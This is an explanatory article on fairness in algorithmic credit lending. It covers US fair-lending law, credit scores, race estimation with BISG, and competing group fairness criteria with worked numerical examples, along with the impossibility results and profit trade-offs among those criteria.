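# Algorithmic fairness in credit lending: error-rate criteria, feedback on applicants and disparate-impact law

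## How does an automated lender decide, and what counts as an error?

Algorithmic fairness in credit lending is the study of how statistical models that approve, reject or price loans affect different groups of people, usually defined by race or sex. US lenders have had a legal duty not to discriminate for about fifty years, and for most of that time they have used algorithms to decide who gets credit and on what terms, as Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Fair Lending Model*. The duty comes from the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which covers mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), which covers all types of credit. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, while disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification.

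Most of the disagreement is about mistakes. Any model will misclassify some applicants, and it may misclassify more in one group than in another.

### From a credit file to a decision

A credit score is a number that ranks people by how likely they are to fall behind on their debts. It is based on a person's credit file, the record of accounts, balances and late payments kept by a private company called a credit bureau. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) describes one common score, VantageScore 4.0, which runs from 300 to 850 and predicts whether a person will fall 90 or more days behind on any account within two years. The competing FICO score predicts the same thing. The bureaus may not use race, income, address or age in the calculation. Lenders typically call a score of 600 or below "subprime", 601 to 660 "near prime" and anything higher "prime".

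Many lenders feed the credit score into their own model, along with facts such as the applicant's income and the size of the loan, to estimate the probability that the applicant will repay. The model's builders train it on past loans with known outcomes. In the simplest version, a logistic regression, each input has a weight, and a fixed S-shaped curve converts the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Training finds the weights that best fit the past outcomes. Online lenders often use far more complex models with thousands of variables (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025, *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*), but these also estimate the probability of repayment. To comply with the law, these lenders leave out race, sex and obvious stand-ins for them.

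The lender still needs a rule for acting on that number. Suppose a repaid loan earns it G and a default costs it L. If the applicant repays with probability p, the expected profit on the loan is

pG − (1 − p)L.

A loan has a positive expected profit when the probability of repayment, p, exceeds the break-even point L/(L + G), where L is the loss on a default and G is the gain on a repaid loan. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan should lend when p exceeds 0.80. If it loses ten times as much, the break-even point rises to about 0.91.

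*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses a sample of 301,536 credit scores from 2003 and a cut-off of 620, which is common for loans at the best rates. At that score, 18% of people defaulted on at least one account over the next 18 to 24 months. If the lender breaks even when the other 82% repay, its loss from a default (L) is 82/18, or about 4.6, times its gain from a repaid loan (G). This ratio is inferred from the cut-off, not taken from any lender's books, and it depends heavily on what counts as a default. At the same score, the chance of default on a particular new loan was only about 2%, which would make L 49 times G.

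A lender can also adjust the interest rate. A higher rate raises G and so lowers the break-even point. Rearranging the formula gives the smallest gain that makes a loan worthwhile, L(1 − p)/p. For an applicant with a 95% chance of repaying, that is about 5% of L. At 85% it is 18% of L, and at 55% it is 82%, which few borrowers could afford.

The US online platform that Coots and colleagues audited approves and prices loans without human involvement. It sets prices roughly as follows. For each period of the loan, the expected loss is the probability of default in that period multiplied by the balance still owed, less the amount the lender expects to recover. Adding these losses together and dividing by the original principal gives the share of the loan that the lender expects to lose. The price is then determined by a target return that rises with this share. An applicant whose risk is misjudged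 may therefore get the loan, but at the wrong rate.

### Four outcomes in two groups

A yes-or-no lending decision has four possible outcomes, because the lender approves or rejects an applicant who would either repay or default. Two of these outcomes are errors. Repayment is usually called the "positive" outcome, so a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults. The lender bears most of the loss, though the borrower is left with a default on file. A false negative is the rejection of someone who would have repaid. This harms the applicant, who goes without credit or turns to a more expensive source, such as a payday loan. The lender forgoes G but never learns of the error, since a rejected applicant has no loan to repay.

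In this hypothetical example, a lender receives 1,000 applications from group A, the disadvantaged group, and 1,000 from group B, the advantaged group. Its model sorts the applicants into four score bands, and within each band the two groups repay at the same rate.

| Score band | Share who would repay | Group A applicants | Group A repayers | Group B applicants | Group B repayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
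| Highest | 95% | 100 | 95 | 600 | 570 |
| Second | 85% | 200 | 170 | 200 | 170 |
| Third | 55% | 300 | 165 | 100 | 55 |
| Lowest | 10% | 400 | 40 | 100 | 10 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 470 | 1,000 | 805 |

A group's base rate is the share of its applicants who would repay. It is 47% for group A and 80.5% for group B. The groups differ only in how their applicants are spread across the bands.

If L is four times G, the lender approves the top two bands and nobody else.

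| Outcome at a cut-off of 0.80 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays (true positive) | 265 | 740 |
| Approved, defaults (false positive) | 35 | 60 |
| Rejected, would have repaid (false negative) | 205 | 65 |
| Rejected, would have defaulted (true negative) | 495 | 135 |

The lender applies one rule to everyone, using a score that is equally accurate in both groups, but it rejects 205 people in group A who would have repaid and only 65 in group B. If L is ten times G, only the highest band qualifies. Defaults then fall to 5 in group A and 30 in group B, while the number of people rejected who would have repaid rises to 375 and 235. Whether either result is unfair depends on which of these numbers should be equal, and fairness criteria differ on that.

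With real credit scores, the same score can correspond to different risks in different groups. Bakker and colleagues found that among Americans aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people fell seriously behind on a debt in the next four years, compared with 47% of White people and 39% of Asian people.

### Why one group's scores may be lower

The same study links credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people, so it can measure racial gaps directly. In 2020 the average credit score was 719 for White Americans, 670 for Hispanic Americans and 621 for Black Americans. The gap between Black and White people was already 95 points at age 25 and was 92 points at age 60.

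Missed payments early in adult life account for most of the racial gap. By age 30, 73% of Black people had been at least 90 days late on at least one account in the previous four years, compared with 36% of White people. The most common cause was an unpaid phone or utility bill that had gone to a debt collector, followed by medical bills. Loans and credit cards mattered less.

Lower income explains only a small part of the gap in missed payments between Black and White people. The study ranks people by income on a scale of 100. Each step up the scale is associated with a delinquency rate 0.35 percentage points lower, and the average Black and White ranks are about 16 steps apart. Income therefore accounts for about 5.5 points of the 37-point gap. With finer measures of income and with wealth added, the explained share rises to a third at most. Bakker and colleagues consider even this an upper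 bound, because they assume that other factors that help people repay tend to go along with having more money.

Family and place seem to matter more. A parent's credit score alone accounts for roughly a third of the gap. Children who moved to counties where people repay more reliably became more reliable borrowers themselves, in proportion to the years they spent there, even when their adult incomes were no higher. Past exclusion could affect repayment through both family and place. Bakker and colleagues cite the collapse of the Freedman's Savings Bank, founded for formerly enslaved people, as the kind of event that may shape a community's financial habits for generations. They call this explanation suggestive, which seems right because their strongest causal evidence is about differences between hometowns, not races.

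Thin credit files, which hold too little history to judge a person by, are a smaller problem than they once appeared. In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lenders, estimated that 11% of adults had no credit record in 2010. It has since corrected that figure to 5.8%, and it puts the 2020 figure at 2.7%, or 7 million people, according to American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was*. NASCUS's *CFPB corrects invisible count as millions struggle to shake credit limbo* (2025) explains that the original data left out records that held only deferred student loans, collections or closed accounts. A further 9.8% of adults have a record but no score, because the record is what Kambara and Luce (2025), who wrote the update, call stale or insufficient. Race makes little difference to whether someone has a file.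 By age 30, 94% of Black Americans have one, compared with 91% of the whole population.

### Estimating race when the lender does not know it

To count errors by group, a lender must know which group each applicant belongs to, and US lenders usually don't have this information outside mortgages. Regulation B, which implements ECOA, forbids creditors to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* sets out the exceptions. Lenders must collect the information for most home loans, and a similar requirement applies to certain small-business loans. They may also ask for it to test their own compliance or to determine who is eligible for a special-purpose credit programme.

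Lenders and regulators therefore estimate race, most often with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains the version that the agency used in its own examinations. It starts from a census list of 151,671 surnames, which covers about 90% of the population and gives the racial make-up of the people who bear each name. It then adjusts those shares for where the applicant lives:

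P(race given surname and place) = P(race given surname) × P(place given race) ÷ the sum of that product over all races.

Of all Americans named Smith, 22.22% are Black, and 6.03% of Black Americans live in California. Multiplying these shares gives 0.0134. The same product for White people is 0.0580, and the products for all six census categories add up to 0.0806. Dividing 0.0134 by 0.0806 gives a 16.6% probability that a person named Smith in California is Black. This is lower than the 22.22% for the surname alone because Black Americans are underrepresented in California. In practice, the calculation uses the applicant's immediate neighbourhood where the address is precise enough.

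The method wrongly assumes that, within a racial group, surname and place of residence are independent. Relatives often share a name and live near one another, and Greengard and Gelman's *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) traces systematic errors to this dependence.

The size of the errors depends on how one uses the probabilities. The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applicants who had reported their race. Adding up each applicant's probability of being Black gave an estimate of 14,262 Black applicants, compared with the 11,871 who had reported being Black. The agency said this was probably because the census figures describe the whole population, whereas mortgage applicants are disproportionately White. Some analysts instead count a person as Black only if the probability is at least 80%. That rule correctly identified only 4,630 of the 11,871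 Black applicants and misclassified 580 other applicants as Black.

Race proxies still misclassify many people when they include first names. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) applied a proxy with first names to 1.85 million North Carolina voters whose self-reported race is on public record. When they gave each voter the most probable label, 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters were labeled White.

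Such mistakes can make a measured disparity smaller or larger. In the invented population, with a cut-off of 0.80, the lender approves 30% of group A and 80% of group B, a gap of 50 points. A proxy might mislabel 300 members of group A as B and 100 members of group B as A. If it picks them at random, each labelled group becomes a mix of both, and the measured gap shrinks to 31 points. But the 300 might instead be the members of group A in the top two bands, perhaps because they live in richer, mostly group B neighbourhoods. In that case the lender rejected almost everyone still labelled A, and the measured gap grows to 75 points.

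The second case has some basis in fact. *STRATA* (2025), which proposes a replacement for BISG, cites earlier research finding that BISG often misclassifies members of minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as White. Xin and colleagues matched the North Carolina data to local car-insurance prices. Blending alone would have cut the measured gap between Black and White premiums by about 36%, but the gap they measured with estimated race was 29% larger than with reported race, because both the labelling errors and the prices varied by neighbourhood.

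McCartan and colleagues' *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) gives the general condition under which the standard estimate is unbiased. Among people with the same surname, location and other recorded characteristics, the outcome must not depend on race. A lender that treated Black and White applicants differently for reasons its records did not capture would break that condition, and an auditor using BISG would get a biased estimate of the disparity.

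## What does each group fairness criterion require of a lender?

A group fairness criterion requires some statistic about a lender's decisions to be equal across groups. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) cites a list of 21 such criteria, though most derive from three ideas: equal approval rates, equal error rates, and scores that mean the same thing in every group.

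Researchers usually write the criteria as conditional probabilities. For example, P(approved | group A) is the probability that the lender approves an applicant, given that the applicant belongs to group A. The definitions assume that someone knows each applicant's group and whether that applicant would repay.

### Equal approval rates

Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share of each group:

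P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B).

In the hypothetical population, the single cut-off of 0.80 misses this by 50 points, with approval rates of 30% and 80%.

The moral idea behind this criterion is that both groups have an equal claim to credit. Its supporters often add that repayment records partly reflect past exclusion, so a lender that relies on them continues that exclusion.

Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender could choose carefully in group B and carelessly in group A, and still comply as long as it approved the same percentage of each. This could happen without ill will if the lender had little data on group A. Second, the criterion rules out perfect prediction whenever the groups' default rates differ. A lender that could foresee every default would approve 47% of group A and 80.5% of group B, which violates demographic parity.

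A weaker version, conditional demographic parity, compares only applicants who are alike in a chosen respect. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) gives the example of men and women with the same credit score, who must have the same chance of approval. Any lender that applies one cut-off to that score passes, even if its overall approval rates are unequal. Whether a lender passes therefore depends on which differences between applicants it may take into account. The same paper extends demographic parity to lenders that sort people into several credit tiers. Each tier must then contain the same share of each group, which stops a lender from approving both groups at the same rate but putting most of one group in the worst tier.

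### Equal error rates

Equal opportunity compares only the people who would repay, and requires equal true positive rates:

P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B).

With the single cut-off, the lender approves 265 of the 470 people in group A who would repay, or 56.4%. In group B, it approves 740 of the 805 who would repay, or 91.9%. The moral idea here is desert, meaning that someone who would repay a loan has a good claim to it, and that belonging to a group should not make the loan harder to get.

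Equalised odds adds a second condition, equal false positive rates:

P(approved | would default, group A) = P(approved | would default, group B).

The single cut-off fails this too, approving 6.6% of the people in group A who would default and 30.8% of those in group B. Equalised odds allows group membership to be related to the decision only through repayment. Kozodoi and colleagues prefer this criterion for lending because both kinds of error can hurt the applicant.

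A lender with perfect foresight would satisfy both criteria, so they avoid one objection to demographic parity. But both use repayment to measure who deserves a loan. If past exclusion has made members of group A less likely to repay, neither criterion corrects for it. With a true positive rate of 91.9% in each group, the lender would approve about 432 people who would repay in group A and 740 in group B, because group A has fewer such people.

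### Scores that mean the same thing

Calibration within groups is about the score, not the decision. Applicants with the same score s must repay at the same rate whatever their group:

P(repays | score s, group A) = P(repays | score s, group B).

A stricter version also requires this rate to equal s, so that 85% of people with a score of 0.85 repay. The moral idea is even-handedness, since a lender that uses a calibrated score holds everyone to the same standard of risk and gains nothing by looking at an applicant's group.

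The hypothetical score is perfectly calibrated because each band has the same repayment rate for both groups. The single cut-off still fails the other three criteria. Calibration does not limit how many members of a group fall in the lower bands.

Calibration also doesn't guarantee that approved borrowers in the two groups repay at the same rate. In the example, 88.3% of approved borrowers in group A repay, compared with 92.5% in group B, because more of group B's borrowers come from the highest band. Kozodoi and colleagues measure this kind of fairness by the gap between these two percentages, so a calibrated score can do badly on their measure.

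Real credit scores are only roughly calibrated by race. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) found that Black borrowers fell seriously behind more often than other people with similar scores, while Asian borrowers and recent immigrants did so less often. Federal Reserve staff compiled the sample, which Hardt and colleagues also used, from credit records drawn in June 2003 and updated in December 2004, and added demographic details from the Social Security Administration. Responsibly's *Demo*, a tutorial for a fairness-testing software package, reproduces some of the figures on a scale from 0 to 100. At a score of 2, 6.4% of Asian people and 2.1% of Black people avoided default. At a score of 98, the gap almost closed, with figures of 99.2% and 98.2%.

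Recalibrating these scores by race would lower Black applicants' scores. Hardt and colleagues therefore regard calibration as a sign that a score uses all the predictive information in group membership, not as a protection against discrimination.

Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, simulate two groups that are equally likely to repay but have different spreads of scores. A lender that applies the same cut-off to both groups then gives fewer loans to one of them.

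### Two lenders with identical statistics

All four criteria use only the score or decision, the applicant's group and whether the applicant repays, not how the lender arrived at the score. Hardt and colleagues use two imaginary lenders to show what the criteria miss as a result.

Hardt and colleagues describe two hypothetical lenders. The first lender's score combines an applicant's financial record with a marker of group membership, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession, that has no connection with repayment among members of the same group. The second lender's score is wealth, which differs between the groups and directly determines the chance of repayment. The numbers are chosen so that scores, groups and repayments have the same joint distribution in both cases. Both scores are calibrated within groups and both violate equalised odds. No test based on these statistics can distinguish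 the two scores, although most people would call the first profiling and be less sure about the second. Hardt and colleagues conclude that a violation is a reason to investigate but does not prove unfairness.

Such an investigation requires looking inside the model. Federal Reserve staff did this with a scoring model they built for the 2007 study. They re-estimated it using people of a single race, so that any input that had worked only as a stand-in for race would lose its weight. The scores barely changed, which suggests that the inputs were not acting as proxies for race. This does not settle whether the scores were fair, since the groups still had very different average scores.

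### What the criteria cost in the example

A lender can satisfy equal opportunity or demographic parity by lowering group A's cut-off and leaving group B's unchanged. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns (L = 4G), the single cut-off yields a profit of 625G, with 125G from group A and 500G from group B.

Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve about 432 of the people in group A who would repay. The top three bands contain 430 of them, so the lender approves all 600 applicants in those bands and about 20 more, chosen at random, from the lowest band. Compared with the single cut-off, this adds 167 repaid loans and 153 defaults, and profit falls to about 178G. Demographic parity requires the lender to approve 800 people in group A, including 200 from the lowest band, where one in ten repays. The 350 defaults in group A turn the lender's overall profit into a loss of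 450G.

A lender that is free to move both cut-offs loses less, because it can also reject more of group B.

| Policy when L = 4G | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Profit, in units of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off of 0.80 | 300 | 800 | 625 |
| Equal opportunity, group B unchanged | 620 | 800 | 178 |
| Demographic parity, group B unchanged | 800 | 800 | −450 |
| Equal opportunity, both cut-offs free | 300 | 478 | 483 |
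| Demographic parity, both cut-offs free | 300 | 300 | 350 |

In the last two rows, group A gets no more loans than it did under the single cut-off. The most profitable way to equalise the groups is to turn away several hundred people in group B, most of whom would have repaid. A regulator who wanted more lending to group A would have to ask for it separately.

### Adjusting an existing score

Hardt and colleagues' method leaves the lender's model as it is and changes only the rule for turning its scores into lending decisions. The lender needs past data on how scores, groups and repayment are related to set the rule, but only each applicant's score and group to apply it.

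The first step is to draw an ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve for each group. Each point on the curve represents one possible cut-off, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. If the cut-off is so high that the lender approves nobody, the point is at the bottom left. As the cut-off falls, the point moves up and to the right, until the lender approves everybody. A more accurate score makes the curve rise more steeply at first, because the lender can approve many people who would repay before it reaches many who would default.

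To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender draws a horizontal line across the graph. The line meets each group's curve at the same true positive rate, and these points give the two cut-offs. The lender then moves the line up or down to find the most profitable pair of cut-offs, which a simple numerical search does quickly.

Equalised odds is harder to achieve because both groups must be at the same point on the graph, and their curves may not cross anywhere useful. In the example, the single cut-off puts group B at a false positive rate of 30.8% and a true positive rate of 91.9%. Group A cannot reach that point because the highest true positive rate its scores allow at that false positive rate is 89.7%.

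The lender can solve this by making some decisions at random. It sets two cut-offs for a group, approves everyone above the higher one, rejects everyone below the lower one, and approves people in between with a fixed probability. By varying the cut-offs and the probability, it can reach any point between the curve and the diagonal that represents pure chance, but no point above the curve. The best available points for both groups therefore lie on whichever curve is lower, and the lender has to treat the better-predicted group as though its score were less accurate than it is.

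In the example, the most profitable rule of this kind approves the top two bands in group A and a random 32% of the third. In group B it approves 95% of the highest band and nobody else, so the other 5% of that band lose out purely by chance. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 67.5% and a false positive rate of 14.7%. The lender makes 435G, with 395 loans to group A and 572 to group B.

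Hardt and colleagues prove that if the original score is the best possible estimate of repayment, no other rule based on the same information does better under the same criterion. They assume that the lender knows each group's curve exactly. In practice, the lender must estimate the curves from data on past borrowers, which is difficult for a small group.

### What the criteria cost with the 2003 scores

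Hardt and colleagues tested the method on the Federal Reserve's 2003 sample, comparing Asian, Black, Hispanic and White people. They call the scores FICO scores, but these were TransRisk scores from the credit bureau TransUnion. They counted a person as a defaulter after the person fell 90 days behind on any account. The imaginary lender's break-even point is again 82%.

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
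|---|---|
| A separate profit-maximising cut-off for each race | 100% |
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Ignoring race costs this lender almost nothing, but it leaves Black people who would repay much less likely to get a loan than White or Asian people who would. Demographic parity reverses that disadvantage, while equal opportunity removes it at less than a quarter of the cost.

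Equalised odds costs the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predict repayment best for White people, and the lender must give up that extra accuracy. The lender also becomes more cautious, so people in every group who would repay find it slightly harder to get a loan.

A real lender can probably learn more from the criteria's ranking by profit than from the percentages. Hardt and colleagues counted default on any account, partly because the resulting higher default rate shows the differences between the criteria more clearly. They also treated everyone in the sample as an applicant for the same loan and did not adjust interest rates for risk. The ranking can also change, as in Wattenberg and colleagues' simulation, where the groups repay equally often and equal opportunity is slightly less profitable than demographic parity.

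### Who pays when the model predicts badly?

Hardt and colleagues also defend equal opportunity because it gives lenders an incentive to predict repayment better. A lender that only maximises profit may find it too expensive to work out which members of a small group would repay, and so reject most of the group, including people who would have repaid. If it must approve the same share of good borrowers in every group, it has to accept more defaults in the group it predicts badly. This shifts the burden of poor prediction from the applicants to the lender, which, unlike them, can reduce it by collecting better data.

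The worked example partly supports this. If the lender learns to predict repayment perfectly in group A, its profit rises by 345G without a fairness criterion, but by 449G if it must satisfy equal opportunity and can adjust both cut-offs. The criterion makes better information about group A more valuable. It has the opposite effect for group B, where perfect prediction is worth 305G without the criterion and only 96G with it.

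Applicants also lose out when the lender moves from the single cut-off to the most profitable version of equal opportunity. The lender gives up 142G, and 286 people in group B who would have repaid no longer get loans.

The incentive can also work in reverse. Fu, Aseri and colleagues (2022), in *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, model a lender that chooses how much to spend on accuracy. More spending helps the lender tell good applicants from bad ones in both groups, but accuracy improves faster in group B. Data from the lending platform Prosper give this assumption some support. On 3,776 loan applications, the researchers' best model was right about 73% of men and 65% of women.

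A lender with a more accurate model can safely lower its cut-offs and approve more people. A single cut-off falls by the same amount for both groups, but equal opportunity requires the lender to lower the cut-off further in group A, where it still has more trouble telling good applicants from bad ones. Spending on accuracy therefore earns the lender less under equal opportunity, so it spends less. If defaults are costly enough relative to the gains from lending, the lower accuracy makes the lender so cautious that it approves fewer good applicants in group A than it would with a single cut-off.

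The two arguments make different assumptions about what the lender can spend money on. Hardt and colleagues consider a lender that can pay for better data on the group it predicts badly. In Fu and colleagues' model, the lender has only one kind of spending, which always helps group B more. Which assumption is more realistic depends on lenders' actual budgets, and neither paper has data on those.

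A lender can compromise by introducing separate cut-offs together with a better model. *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022) examined this using US credit records from 2000 to 2021, comparing people in low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods with people elsewhere. With a single cut-off, people who would not default were about 6 percentage points less likely to be classed as good risks if they lived in the poorer neighbourhoods. Separate cut-offs greatly reduced this gap but also let through more people who later defaulted. Replacing logistic regression with a more flexible machine-learning model partly offset that increase. Meursault and colleagues say it is unclear whether US law allows lenders to use separate cut-offs.

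### Later measurements of the profit cost

Kozodoi and colleagues tested eight ways of making a model fairer across seven credit datasets of 1,000 to 307,511 applicants. The groups were people under 25 and over 25, so the results may not carry over to race. Bringing the difference in error rates between the groups below 0.2 reduced profit by an average of 4.91%, and removing it completely reduced profit by more than 35%.

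Adding a penalty for unfairness while training the model cost 4% of profit and narrowed the gap in error rates by 9%. Changing uncertain decisions in favour of younger applicants narrowed the gap by 75% but cost 31% of profit. The adjustment that Hardt and colleagues designed for equalised odds did worst, costing 60% of profit and widening the gap by 11%. One possible reason is that a small group's curve is hard to estimate. In one dataset, only 2% of applicants were under 25.

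There are two reasons to be careful with the 4.91% figure. First, Kozodoi and colleagues measure the gap by adding the difference in false positive rates to the difference in true positive rates and taking the absolute value of the sum, so the two differences can cancel out. A model that wrongly rejected more young people and also wrongly approved more of them could have a measured gap of zero. Second, their calculations assume small losses on defaults. A repaid loan earns 26.64% of the amount lent, and their assumptions imply an average loss of 27.5% on a default, so L roughly equals G. A lender that loses four or five times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan would probably pay more for the same reduction.

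Among the models tested, those with smaller gaps in approval rates between groups also tended to have smaller gaps in error rates, with a rank correlation of 0.95. A lender that starts with large gaps may therefore be able to narrow both, although it generally cannot eliminate both at once.

The more recent *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) also reports a small cost, but for a different criterion, which compares the effort that lending decisions require of applicants. It adds a penalty for unequal effort when training the model. One setting of the penalty reduced the disparity by more than 80%, with only a modest fall in profit. Equalising effort does not equalise approvals or errors, so this result doesn't show what equal opportunity or equalised odds would cost a lender today.

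## Why can the criteria not all hold at once?

In the worked example, every rule that equalised one rate left another unequal. No other rule would have equalised them all, because the rates depend on one another and on each group's base rate.

The conflict became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black people high risk nearly twice as often as White people. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that defendants labelled high risk reoffended at similar rates whatever their race.

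### How the error rates constrain each other

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the dispute with a short piece of algebra that applies equally to loans. Let p be a group's base rate and v the share of its approved applicants who repay. Out of N applicants, the lender approves p × N × the true positive rate who repay. For each of them it also approves (1 − v)/v people who default. Dividing the number of approved defaulters by (1 − p)N, the number of applicants who would default, gives

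false positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − v)/v] × true positive rate.

At the single cut-off of 0.80, v is 92.5% in group B and 88.3% in group A. The formula gives 4.128 × 0.0811 × 0.919 = 0.308 for group B and 0.887 × 0.132 × 0.564 = 0.066 for group A. These match the false positive rates of 30.8% and 6.6% found by counting.

The term p/(1 − p) is the odds that an applicant would repay, and it is 4.66 times as high in group B as in group A. If both groups have the same v and the same true positive rate, group B's false positive rate must therefore be 4.66 times group A's. When base rates are unequal, a lender can equalise at most two of v, the true positive rate and the false positive rate, unless none of its borrowers default.

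The lender has to choose which one to leave unequal:

- **True positive rates.** Group A's would have to be 4.66 times group B's, so the lender could approve at most 21% of the people in group B who would repay.
- **False positive rates.** People in group B who would default would be 4.66 times as likely to get a loan as their counterparts in group A.
- **Repayment among approved borrowers.** Under the equalised-odds rule from the worked example, about 80% of approved borrowers in group A repay, compared with 95% in group B.

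Chouldechova thinks the last option may be best in some cases, because equalising only one error rate can widen the gap in the other.

The further apart the base rates are, the more this matters. If v were 92.5% and the true positive rate 91.9% in both groups, the false positive rates would be 30.8% in group B and 6.6% in group A. If group A's base rate were 75% instead of 47%, its false positive rate would be 22.4%. *The Fairness Impossibility Theorem*, by the blogger davidhoze, reports a 2023 finding by Bell and colleagues that the conflict is milder in practice if lenders and other users accept deviations of 2% to 10%. That would help a lender whose groups repay at similar rates, but not the one in the example.

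### The conflict within the scores themselves

Chouldechova's identity is about decisions made at a particular cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result about the scores, before anyone chooses a cut-off. They consider three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group, in the strict sense that it equals the repayment rate.
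- People who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
- People who would default have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the score predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The proof is short. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who would repay. If y is the average score of those who would repay and x the average score of those who would default, then

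(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y).

The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the base rates are almost equal.

In the worked example, people who would repay have an average score of 0.70 in group A and 0.89 in group B. People who would default average 0.27 and 0.45, respectively. Changing the cut-off does not change these averages. The theorem applies however the lender produced the scores, including when they are a loan officer's estimates rather than an algorithm's.

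A lender can still equalise the error rates of its decisions under the theorem. Hardt and colleagues' adjustment does this without changing a calibrated score, but the same score then leads to different decisions in different groups. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend one criterion over the others.

Demographic parity also conflicts with equalised odds when base rates differ. A group's approval rate is p × its true positive rate + (1 − p) × its false positive rate, where p is the share of the group who would repay. If two groups have the same error rates but different values of p, their approval rates can match only when the true and false positive rates are equal. The lender would then approve the same proportion of applicants who would default as of those who would repay, which is no better than choosing at random.

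The exception for equal base rates is of limited use because it guarantees only that some score satisfies the three conditions, and that score may give everyone the same number.

### Why one cut-off produces unequal error rates

Suppose that 70% of each group would repay. The lender knows little about group A, so everyone in it scores 0.70. In group B, half the applicants score 0.95 and half score 0.45. The scores are calibrated and the base rates are equal, but a cut-off of 0.80 approves half of group B and nobody in group A. The true positive rate is 68% in group B and zero in group A.

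Economists call this problem inframarginality. The margin is the lender's cut-off for approval. Error rates and default rates are averages that include people far from the margin, so they depend on how risk is distributed within a group as well as on the lender's standard. In the main example, approved borrowers in group A therefore default more often than those in group B, even though the lender applies the same cut-off to both.

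This is a problem for the "outcome test", a popular test of discrimination proposed by the economist Gary Becker, which compares how often approved borrowers in each group repay. The reasoning is that if minority borrowers repay more often, the lender has probably held them to a higher standard. The lender in the worked example treats equally risky applicants alike, yet it would appear to favour group A under the outcome test and group B under a comparison of approval rates.

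*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) shows that both tests can point to the wrong group. In its example, police officers search drivers in a red group if the chance of finding contraband is at least 30%, and drivers in a blue group if it is at least 35%. They search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. The same figures can arise when the blue group's cut-off is 25%, if it is easier to tell guilty from innocent drivers in that group. The officers are then harsher on blue drivers, but both tests still suggest that they are harsher on red ones.

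Comparing only similar applicants does not fully solve the problem. An analyst might adjust approval rates for credit score, income and savings, but *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) points out that such comparisons usually assume the analyst has all the relevant variables. Coots and colleagues compare profits instead of default rates, which avoids part of the problem if the lender prices each loan by its risk.

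### The case for accurate scores and a single cut-off

If unequal error rates are an ordinary result of treating equally risky people alike, perhaps a lender should not try to equalise them. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) gives this view a mathematical basis. The paper is about detaining defendants before trial, but its reasoning also applies to loans. If the decision-maker knows everyone's true risk and each kind of error is equally serious whoever it affects, the best rule is a single risk cut-off for everyone. Any other rule approves some people while rejecting others who are more likely to repay. The best rule that satisfies demographic parity or equal false positive rates generally needs a separate cut-off for each group.

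The same happens with equal opportunity in the worked example. The most profitable policy that satisfies it approves 200 people in group A who have an 85% chance of repaying but rejects 122 people in group B who have a 95% chance.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) also argue, in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, that setting different cut-offs for different groups can harm both groups. A borrower gains from the loan but also suffers most of the personal harm from a default, including fees and damaged credit. Effects on neighbours, such as lower property values after a foreclosure, fall mostly on the borrower's own community. A cut-off that correctly balances these gains and losses is the best one for each group considered separately. If a lender then moves the groups' cut-offs apart, one group may get loans that are too risky for it, while the other loses loans that would have helped.

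This supports a single cut-off, but not necessarily the one a lender would choose, because the break-even point L/(L + G) reflects the lender's gains and losses, not the borrower's. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that a bank's best cut-off may differ from society's.

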